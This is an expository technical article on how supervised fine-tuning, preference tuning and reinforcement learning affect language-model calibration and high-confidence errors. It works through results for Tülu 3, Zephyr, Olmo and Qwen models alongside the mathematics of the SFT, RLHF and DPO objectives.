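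A reasoning model's confidence can be measured at different points, such as before its chain of thought or after it completes an answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs with guidance from a stronger model. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before its chain of thought, but its confidence was the most useful of the three for choosing among completed answers.

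### High-confidence errors across Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues also ran their 22,267 questions on the four checkpoints of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The second and third columns show percentages of all questions.

| Checkpoint | Right, score of at least 0.95 | Wrong, score of at least 0.95 | Errors among answers scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% (63) | 4.1% |
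| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13.5% |

High-confidence errors increased at every stage, and by the end they were 13.7 times as common as in the base model, or 13.5 times if one uses the unrounded counts. The rate of such errors is the share of answers above the threshold multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong:

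$$\text{Base: } 6.77\% \times 4.1\% \approx 0.28\%$$

$$\text{RLVR: } 28.45\% \times 13.5\% \approx 3.83\%$$

The first factor grew 4.2-fold and the second 3.25-fold. Growth in the first would be harmless if the model had simply learned more, because more of its answers would then deserve a high score. Growth in the second is more worrying, because answers that scored at least 0.95 were right 96% of the time in the base model and 87% of the time after RLVR. For anyone who accepts such answers without checking them, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would more than triple.

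In the table, which stage contributed most to the errors depends on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or a difference. SFT produced the largest ratio, multiplying errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. DPO produced the largest difference, adding 363 errors, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR.

Measurements at the first token of the answer are inconclusive. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens, fell from 3.63 to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 at the last checkpoint, with the largest fall at SFT. The first value corresponds to an even choice among about 38 tokens and the last to about 7. The average gap between the two highest logits rose from 1.26 to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02 over the same checkpoints, with the largest rise at DPO. The top token was typically 3.5 times as probable as the runner-up at the start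 and 7.6 times at the end.

Chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain these steps. It would typically change the difference between the DPO and RLVR counts by about 40, and the observed difference was 231. But each stage had only one training run, so the results do not show how much a second run with the same recipe would differ.

### Sharpening or miscalibration?

These changes are direct evidence of sharpening, but the evidence of miscalibration is weaker. After RLVR, 87% of the answers scoring at least 0.95 were correct. If the score is the model's confidence, the model was overconfident on these answers by at least 8 percentage points. But the correct answers averaged three tokens, and a three-token answer can score 0.95 with a total probability of only 0.86. If total probability is the measure of confidence, the model might be well calibrated on these answers.

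The model was probably still overconfident. Many of these answers must have scored well above the minimum, and other wordings of the same answer would add to its probability. Confirming this would require the average total probability or agreement among samples. The stage table includes neither of these, nor the ECE and overall accuracy of each checkpoint.

Answer length may explain part of the change at the SFT step. Huang and colleagues describe the answers as about 3.2 tokens long at every stage, but the base model's correct answers averaged 2.5 tokens and the SFT model's 3.1. If the first token has a probability of 0.88 and the rest are certain, a two-token answer scores 0.94 and a three-token answer 0.96. The longer answer passes the threshold even though the model is no more certain of the fact. Lengths barely changed from SFT to RLVR, so length is less likely to explain the later steps.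 A chat template is also unlikely to explain them, provided that all three post-trained checkpoints received the same one.

### Conflicting counts

The paper's tables give inconsistent counts of the base models' high-confidence errors. For Mistral 7B, the count is 97 in the comparison of pairs, 63 in the template test and 186 in the table of stages. The 186 is for an older version of the model (v0.1 instead of v0.3), but the change of version does not explain the difference between 97 and 63. For Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point of Tülu 3, the counts are 38, 23 and 63. If the correct count were 23, SFT would have multiplied the errors by 11, not 4.

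Accuracy fell after post-training for every model in the comparison of pairs, but rose for the same models in a separate breakdown by dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 55% to 46% in the comparison, and from 39% to 51% with the breakdown's two datasets combined. The paper does not explain the reversal, which might come from different prompts or marking rules.

Another discrepancy affects the DPO step. Huang and colleagues ran their own short DPO training on a Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and counted 102 high-confidence errors afterwards, while the stage table lists 258 for the SFT checkpoint before DPO. They got the 102 without example questions in the prompt, so the prompt format may explain more of the difference than the training does.

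The overall direction of change holds despite these problems, because in every version of the counts the instruct models with their chat templates made at least ten times as many high-confidence errors as their base models. The rise from SFT to DPO to RLVR is also credible, since it comes from a single table and does not depend on the disputed base count. The exact multiples are not very reliable, and neither is any claim about how post-training changed accuracy on these questions.

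### Two measurements of Mistral and DPO

Huang and colleagues measured a second series, Zephyr, in which other developers trained Mistral 7B v0.1 first on conversations and then with DPO.

| Checkpoint | High-confidence errors | Tokens per wrong answer | First-token entropy | Gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 186 | 3.2 | 3.15 | 1.59 |
| SFT | 13 | 12.5 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
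| DPO | 655 | 40.9 | 0.70 | 3.85 |

SFT seems to have nearly eliminated high-confidence errors, and DPO seems to have multiplied them by 50. Both changes are hard to interpret because the answers grew from a few words to several sentences. The SFT result also depends on the confidence threshold. At the original threshold, the SFT model made about one-fourteenth as many such errors as the base model, but when Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, it made about 10% more (1,473 compared with 1,341).

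Huang and colleagues consider the first-token measurements unaffected by this problem. That is reasonable for Tülu 3, whose answers are short, but less so for Zephyr. If a model begins nearly every reply with "The", its first-token entropy is close to zero even when the model is uncertain about the rest of the answer. Zephyr's SFT stage also narrowed the gap between the top two tokens while lowering the entropy, which may reflect a narrower range of opening words more than greater certainty about facts.

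Nakkiran and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in a similar series built on the same base model by measuring agreement in meaning among answers sampled at a temperature of 1. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the model trained with both SFT and DPO was much worse calibrated.

This is the better evidence that a DPO stage harmed calibration, because it compares confidence with accuracy and does not depend on answer length. The post-trained models received additional formatting instructions that the base model did not, but this cannot easily explain a difference between SFT and DPO. The result comes from one series, so it applies only to DPO with that data, starting from that SFT model.

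The two teams' results differ more on SFT. High-confidence errors rose fourfold after SFT in Tülu 3, whereas the Mistral SFT model stayed fairly calibrated. The teams used different measures and different training data. Tülu 3's SFT used about 940,000 examples of many kinds, while Zephyr's used about 200,000 conversations. Measuring agreement on all four Tülu 3 checkpoints would show whether its SFT stage harmed calibration or mainly made the wording more predictable.

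### Other staged measurements

Tests of the Olmo series cover related abilities, but they don't compare confidence with accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines how well models recall information from earlier in the prompt. In Olmo 2 7B, failures per 400 attempts fell from 194 to 58 with SFT, then to 49 with DPO and 48 with RLVR. Nearly all the improvement came with SFT, but according to the paper, such differences do not isolate the effect of an objective. In an Olmo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Recall thus barely changed in one reinforcement learning run and declined in the other, but the two runs differed in their data and starting points.

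*Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked individual claims in the longer answers of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and found that factual reliability improved over the later training stages. DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and RLVR then raised the proportion of claims that were supported. Tülu 3, however, made more high-confidence errors after the same two kinds of training. Both results can be right, because a model may make fewer false claims overall while assigning higher probabilities to those that remain. Nobody has shown that this happened in either model, because the two tests used different models and different questions.

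*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. For Olmo 3 7B and 32B, the probes made fewer errors on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints than on the base model. A model can therefore become overconfident in its answers even as information about truth becomes easier to extract from its internal activity.

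Changes inside the network also need not follow the same pattern as confidence. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many independent directions the network's internal vectors used at each stage of Tülu 3.1, a later version of Tülu 3. That number grew during SFT and DPO and shrank during RLVR, whereas Tülu 3's output probabilities became more concentrated at all three stages. A drop in the number of directions is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring the probabilities of the network's answers.

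## What supervised fine-tuning changes

SFT minimises the same log loss as pretraining, but only over the written answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p\left(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Because this loss is proper, SFT should preserve calibration, at least on new questions similar to the training prompts.

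Measurements of calibration after SFT only partly agree. The Mistral SFT model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested stayed fairly well calibrated, while high-confidence errors rose fourfold at the SFT step of Tülu 3. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 2 7B had an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR, all worse than the base model. The confidence score behind these figures averages token probabilities, so predictable words in a longer answer raise the score. With two other confidence scores, ECE for the same model fell from the SFT checkpoint to the last one, from 0.300 to 0.205 when the model stated its confidence as a number and from 0.258 to 0.191 when confidence was based on agreement among samples.

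A proper loss might still produce overconfidence or false claims for three likely reasons: the prompts cover a narrow range, training repeats the same answers, and the writers of those answers draw on facts the model has not learned.

### Narrow prompts

The SFT loss corrects a model's probabilities only on the kinds of prompts in the training data. Suppose those prompts are easy and the model's top answer is right 95% of the time. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on these prompts. On harder questions unlike those in the training data, where its top answer is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.35.

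Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) give a more formal version of this explanation in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They use a theorem that sets an upper limit on calibration and classification errors on data unlike the training set. The limit is looser when the network's internal features are more redundant, and earlier work found that fine-tuning increases this redundancy. However, a looser limit allows larger errors without showing that they occur.

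In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on two instruction datasets, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on four-option exam questions in 42 languages.

| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
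| Gemma 2 2B | ECE | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| | Accuracy | 32.6% | 37.2% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | ECE | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| | Accuracy | 35.4% | 37.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| | Accuracy | 43.1% | 43.9% | 44.0% |

Calibration worsened in all six runs even though accuracy rose, so SFT alone can make a model overconfident. In Yoruba, a language absent from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, as expected if the prompts were too narrow. On a second benchmark with up to ten options per question, however, Mistral's calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.150 to about 0.13 after fine-tuning on either dataset.

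### Repeated passes over single answers

Most SFT prompts come with a single answer. In the earlier example, A is right for 60% of the questions, and the model cannot distinguish those from the rest. After several passes through the data, the model may identify individual questions by their wording, and it can then lower the training loss further by giving each recorded answer a probability near 1. If it is just as confident on new questions, where it still cannot distinguish the two groups, it will be badly overconfident.

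In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions, sorted by whether the model could already answer them. When they trained it on questions it could answer, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained it on questions it could not answer, confidence and accuracy rose together. At step 600, the AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the model trained on known ones.

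The proposed explanation is that the model quickly learns to give answers it already knows, and further training then mostly raises the probabilities of those answers. Removing a quarter of the training examples whose answers the model already knew improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another.

The number of fine-tuning passes can also change how well a confidence score separates good answers from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 confidence scores across six models and three datasets. It measures this separation with the prediction rejection ratio, which fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next over ten passes. The result of comparing a model before and after SFT therefore depends on when training stopped.

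### Writers who know more than the model

Leo Gao pointed out in his 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a person who writes demonstrations may know more than the model trained to imitate those demonstrations. Suppose a prompt asks where a minor poet was born. The base model gives the right town a probability of 0.4. It would begin its answer with a flat statement 70% of the time and with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" 30% of the time. The writer has looked up the answer and states it without a hedge.

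Opening without a hedge adds −ln 0.7, or 0.36, to the loss, and naming the town adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Learning the town lowers the loss only on this question, while learning to drop the hedge lowers it on every question in the dataset, because all the writers state their answers without hedging. The unhedged phrasing therefore generalises to new questions. If the model is 40% sure of its answer to each of 100 new questions, it states all 100 answers without a hedge, and 60 are false.

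The model may still assign the towns token probabilities of 0.4, which would still be perfectly calibrated. A mismatch in knowledge therefore predicts more false claims and overconfident wording, but not necessarily miscalibrated token probabilities.

The same mismatch can arise when a stronger model writes the demonstrations. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that training weaker models on answers from a model such as GPT-4 may make them hallucinate more.

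Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model fine-tuned on questions it cannot answer learns one blind guess for all of them, with probabilities that match the overall mix of answers in those training examples. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on exam questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another they were all B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

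A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question is well calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over the four letters. On an open question, the equivalent is to give a plausible name or date that is probably wrong. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. This did not happen when they placed the same number of these replies at random, so the model had learned to associate the reply with unfamiliarity.

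### Training on new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of what happens when SFT data contain facts a model does not know. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times, using ten sets of example questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten sets. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 passes over the data.

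The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. By 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A linear equation fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

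$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the equivalent share for unknown examples. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all the examples.

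Some of the new errors were about facts the model had reliably known. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training only on highly known facts left this accuracy at about 98%. Stopping early avoided most of the drop, as did replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The study measured accuracy, not confidence, and it used one model, short answers and far more passes than developers usually make.

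*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later replicated the result on other models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Ordinary instruction data did less damage. SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%.

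Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis in its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. Both kinds train the model to state things it does not know. But with a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the model forgot more when its internal representations of the invented names were more similar to those of real cities.

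These results suggest that new facts interfere with similar old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues that learning a fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

The experiment does not rule out a learned habit of guessing, because random identifiers are easy to distinguish from real places and the model might have learned to guess only about identifiers. It also tests facts the model used to know, while Kang and colleagues tested questions the model could not answer. SFT could add false claims both by damaging old knowledge and by teaching the model to guess.

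Removing unknown facts from SFT data should protect the model's knowledge, but it leaves in the examples that made Wang and colleagues' models most overconfident. The two findings are compatible because one concerns accuracy and the other the match between accuracy and confidence.

### One model trained three ways

The main evidence that SFT is the benign stage comes from *Know When You're Wrong*, by researchers at Amazon. They trained three copies of Qwen3 4B Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO.

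In four of the seven tasks, the model chose a label, and its confidence was that label's probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed labels added up to one. In the other three, mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA, with and without retrieved documents), the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes", rescaled in the same way over "Yes" and "No".

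The researchers trained the SFT copy on the correct labels. For mathematics and trivia, they sampled the model's own answers and kept the correct ones as demonstrations. They also trained the copy to judge a mix of right and wrong answers. The GRPO copy received a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The DPO copy learned to prefer the SFT answers to random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia answers, to an empty string.

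| Task | Accuracy, start → SFT | AUROC, start → SFT | ECE, start → SFT | ECE, DPO | ECE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 84.4% → 89.3% | 0.817 → 0.839 | 0.149 → 0.013 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2% → 83.5% | 0.803 → 0.847 | 0.196 → 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| AG News (news topics) | 85.6% → 90.4% | 0.750 → 0.842 | 0.132 → 0.022 | 0.101 | 0.108 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 79.6% → 91.3% | 0.809 → 0.898 | 0.182 → 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
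| GSM8K | 92.5% → 94.6% | 0.773 → 0.897 | 0.069 → 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2% → 52.5% | 0.829 → 0.908 | 0.255 → 0.050 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7% → 72.3% | 0.863 → 0.924 | 0.158 → 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.150 |
| Average | 78.2% → 82.0% | 0.806 → 0.879 | 0.163 → 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.135 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) by about four fifths. Higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell slightly. When the original model's trivia answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, the fifth-lowest group had an average confidence of 1.000 but an accuracy of only 45%. After SFT, the equivalent group had an average confidence of 0.457 and an accuracy of 44%.

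ECE fell on all seven tasks with both GRPO and DPO, although the paper's abstract says that both methods made confidence less reliable. Average AUROC barely changed with GRPO, at 0.809, and fell to 0.785 with DPO, so only DPO made the confidence ranking clearly worse. The starting model had already been through Qwen's own reinforcement learning and was overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair overconfidence much better than DPO or GRPO can with the same data, but not that DPO or GRPO would make a calibrated model overconfident.

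The setup was also unusually favourable to SFT. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data, and training made only about one and a half passes over that data. The model itself generated the mathematics and trivia demonstrations, which made them less likely to contain unfamiliar facts. Training on GSM8K's original solutions instead lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%. The yes/no examples also directly trained the model to report its confidence, which ordinary SFT does not do.

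The tasks also provide little evidence about longer answers, because a label leaves no room for hedging or for several claims of varying certainty. On TriviaQA, the researchers measured the probability of "Yes" rather than that of the answer itself, so the answer's probability could have remained too high.

### When SFT preserves calibration

SFT is most likely to preserve calibration when the training prompts resemble the questions people will later ask and training stops before the model memorises individual answers. Even then, the model can make false claims. If the demonstrations always answer questions that the model can't answer itself, it may learn to guess on similar questions, even while its token probabilities remain calibrated. Training it long enough to memorise the new facts can also cause errors about things it used to know.

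## What preference tuning changes

SFT moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, while preference tuning deliberately moves them towards the better answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but its developers don't want it to repeat the misconception in half of its replies. Preference tuning can therefore make a calibrated model overconfident even if the raters never make a mistake.

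### The RLHF objective

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(*d*), where *d* is the difference between their rewards and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model π to maximise

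$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT checkpoint where training starts, and the constant β sets its strength. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers.

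Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward changes the odds more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

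Consider again the questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right otherwise, and which the model cannot tell apart. The reference model is calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.6. Suppose that raters check every answer and the reward for a right answer is always *R* higher than for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability *p*, the share of its answers that are right is

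$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

The average reward therefore rises linearly with *p* up to *p* = 1, whereas log loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Only the KL penalty keeps *p* below 1. A's average reward is 0.2*R* higher than B's, which gives the following optimal probabilities.

| *R*/β | Probability given to A | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 53% |
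| 3 | 0.73 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.998 | 60% |

Answer A is right 60% of the time in every row, so any *R* above zero makes the model overconfident. The model makes fewer false statements as it becomes more overconfident, because it gives the less likely answer less often.

### Sharpening as a power

A calibrated model's more probable answers are right more often, so a reward for correctness tends to rise with the reference model's probability. Suppose that the reward is exactly *c* times the log of that probability. The solution then becomes

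$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

If *c* is 1.5β, training raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A split of 0.60 and 0.40 becomes 0.279 and 0.101, then 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling. This is equivalent to multiplying the logits by 2.5, so sampling at a temperature of 2.5, which divides them by 2.5, restores 0.60 and 0.40 exactly. For answers of several tokens, the correction is only approximate because applying a temperature to each token differs from applying the inverse power to the whole answer.

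Correcting a confidence score this way doesn't require sampling the answer at the same temperature. In the example, always choosing A gives 60% right answers, sampling from the sharpened model gives 55%, and sampling at a temperature of 2.5 gives 52%. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of trade-off in GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell when a change of sampling temperature made its uncertainty a better guide to its errors.

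A temperature also cannot undo a reward that changes which answer is most probable. Suppose raters like B's phrasing and its reward is higher than A's by β. The model then gives A a probability of 0.36 and B 0.64. Higher temperatures bring both closer to 0.5, but B remains more probable. Since B is right only 40% of the time, the model stays overconfident in B by at least 10 percentage points at every temperature.

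Uneven sharpening is another problem, because a single temperature can't correct it. If preference tuning raises the probabilities to the power 2.5 on history questions but leaves them unchanged on science questions, a temperature of 2.5 corrects the history probabilities but makes the science answers underconfident. A science answer correctly assigned a probability of 0.60 would drop to 0.54.

### The DPO loss

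DPO removes the separate reward model by rearranging the RLHF solution. The reward of an answer equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss for a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

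The margin *m*, which starts at zero, measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. If raters always judge a pair the same way, the slope of the loss is −βσ(−β*m*), which is negative at every finite margin, as Huang and colleagues also prove. The loss therefore approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches a minimum. For β = 0.1, the loss falls as follows:

| Margin | Odds of the preferred answer multiplied by | Loss |
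|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 |

This alone does not distinguish DPO from SFT, since SFT's loss on a single written answer also keeps falling until the answer's probability reaches 1. When SFT examples conflict, the probability stops rising at the answer's true frequency. Conflicting judgments also stop DPO, but at a different point.

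The DPO loss is proper for predicting which answer raters will choose, but not for the probabilities a model gives to answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' description of DPO as training without a proper loss is true in the second sense. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers. The loss is lowest when the predicted share, σ(β*m*), is 0.7, where the margin *m* is the log of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second. At β = 0.1, this requires a margin of 8.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800. If the reference model gave the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the trained model gives the first more than 0.999. With β = 1, it would give 0.78. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a model favours an answer more strongly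 than raters do.

Many preference datasets contain few conflicting judgments because each pair is judged only once. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes such one-sided preferences as typical and warns that DPO then overfits them and ignores the KL penalty. In Olmo 3's preference data, the larger of two models wrote the preferred answer in every pair, so any consistent difference between the models' writing also distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones.

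A large margin in DPO does not necessarily make a model certain of a fact. If the two answers have 200 tokens each, a margin of 10 could come from a shift of only 0.05 per token. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, and it does not determine which other answers gain the lost probability. Whether DPO makes a model overconfident on short factual questions therefore has to be measured.

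### What limits the margin

The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model writes during training, and if the rewards are finite, the optimal probabilities never reach 0 or 1. DPO has no such penalty outside its answer pairs. The reference model sets the starting point for the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and β determines how soon the pressure to widen that margin fades. The slope of the loss falls to about 1% of its initial value at a margin of 50 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 10 when β = 0.5. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a test of training methods on small puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger β to stay stable and avoid overfitting.

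A separately fitted reward model also provides some restraint, because it may not learn an extreme score for every pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises an argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO loses this restraint and can converge on a single answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises as the margin grows beyond it.

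Developers can also limit the margin by stopping training early. Huang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with standard DPO for ten passes over the data and tested it on their factual questions.

| Passes | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | ECE | Gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 4.12 |
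| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 4.51 |

The model made 1,615 high-confidence errors before this training, and the first pass added only 15. Most of the damage came from repeated passes, with ECE rising by 0.128 between the first and the tenth. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, 0.047 of that rise came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. On Qwen3 8B, however, DPO did not make the gap between the top two logits grow out of control, so a loss without a minimum doesn't always make a model much more certain about facts.

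### Token probabilities before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the token probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the lettered options with its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much worse. The plots are mainly of historical interest now, and they don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-4's post-training also included SFT.

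GPT-4's results illustrate that truthfulness and calibration can move in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions. The improvement probably did not come from greater knowledge, since OpenAI reported on its *GPT-4* announcement page that RLHF did not improve exam scores and lowered them unless the developers worked to prevent it.

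Kadavath and colleagues tested whether RLHF harms calibration simply by sharpening the model's probabilities. They plotted the calibration of an RLHF model, made from their own base models, on three evaluations. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three. This supports the sharpening explanation, because one temperature would work everywhere if RLHF had raised all probabilities to the same power. They also pointed to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a low temperature. They described the calibration test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

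The simple explanation fits later DPO models less well. Xiao and colleagues measured the token probabilities of lettered answers to exam questions after DPO, then after fitting a temperature, and then after further SFT on 3,000 exam questions.

| Model | ECE after DPO | With a fitted temperature | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
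| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error. Each answer was a single letter, so if DPO had only raised all of a calibrated model's probabilities to the same power, temperature scaling should have removed nearly all of the error. The rest could come from uneven sharpening, changes in how the model ranked the answers, or miscalibration that existed before DPO.

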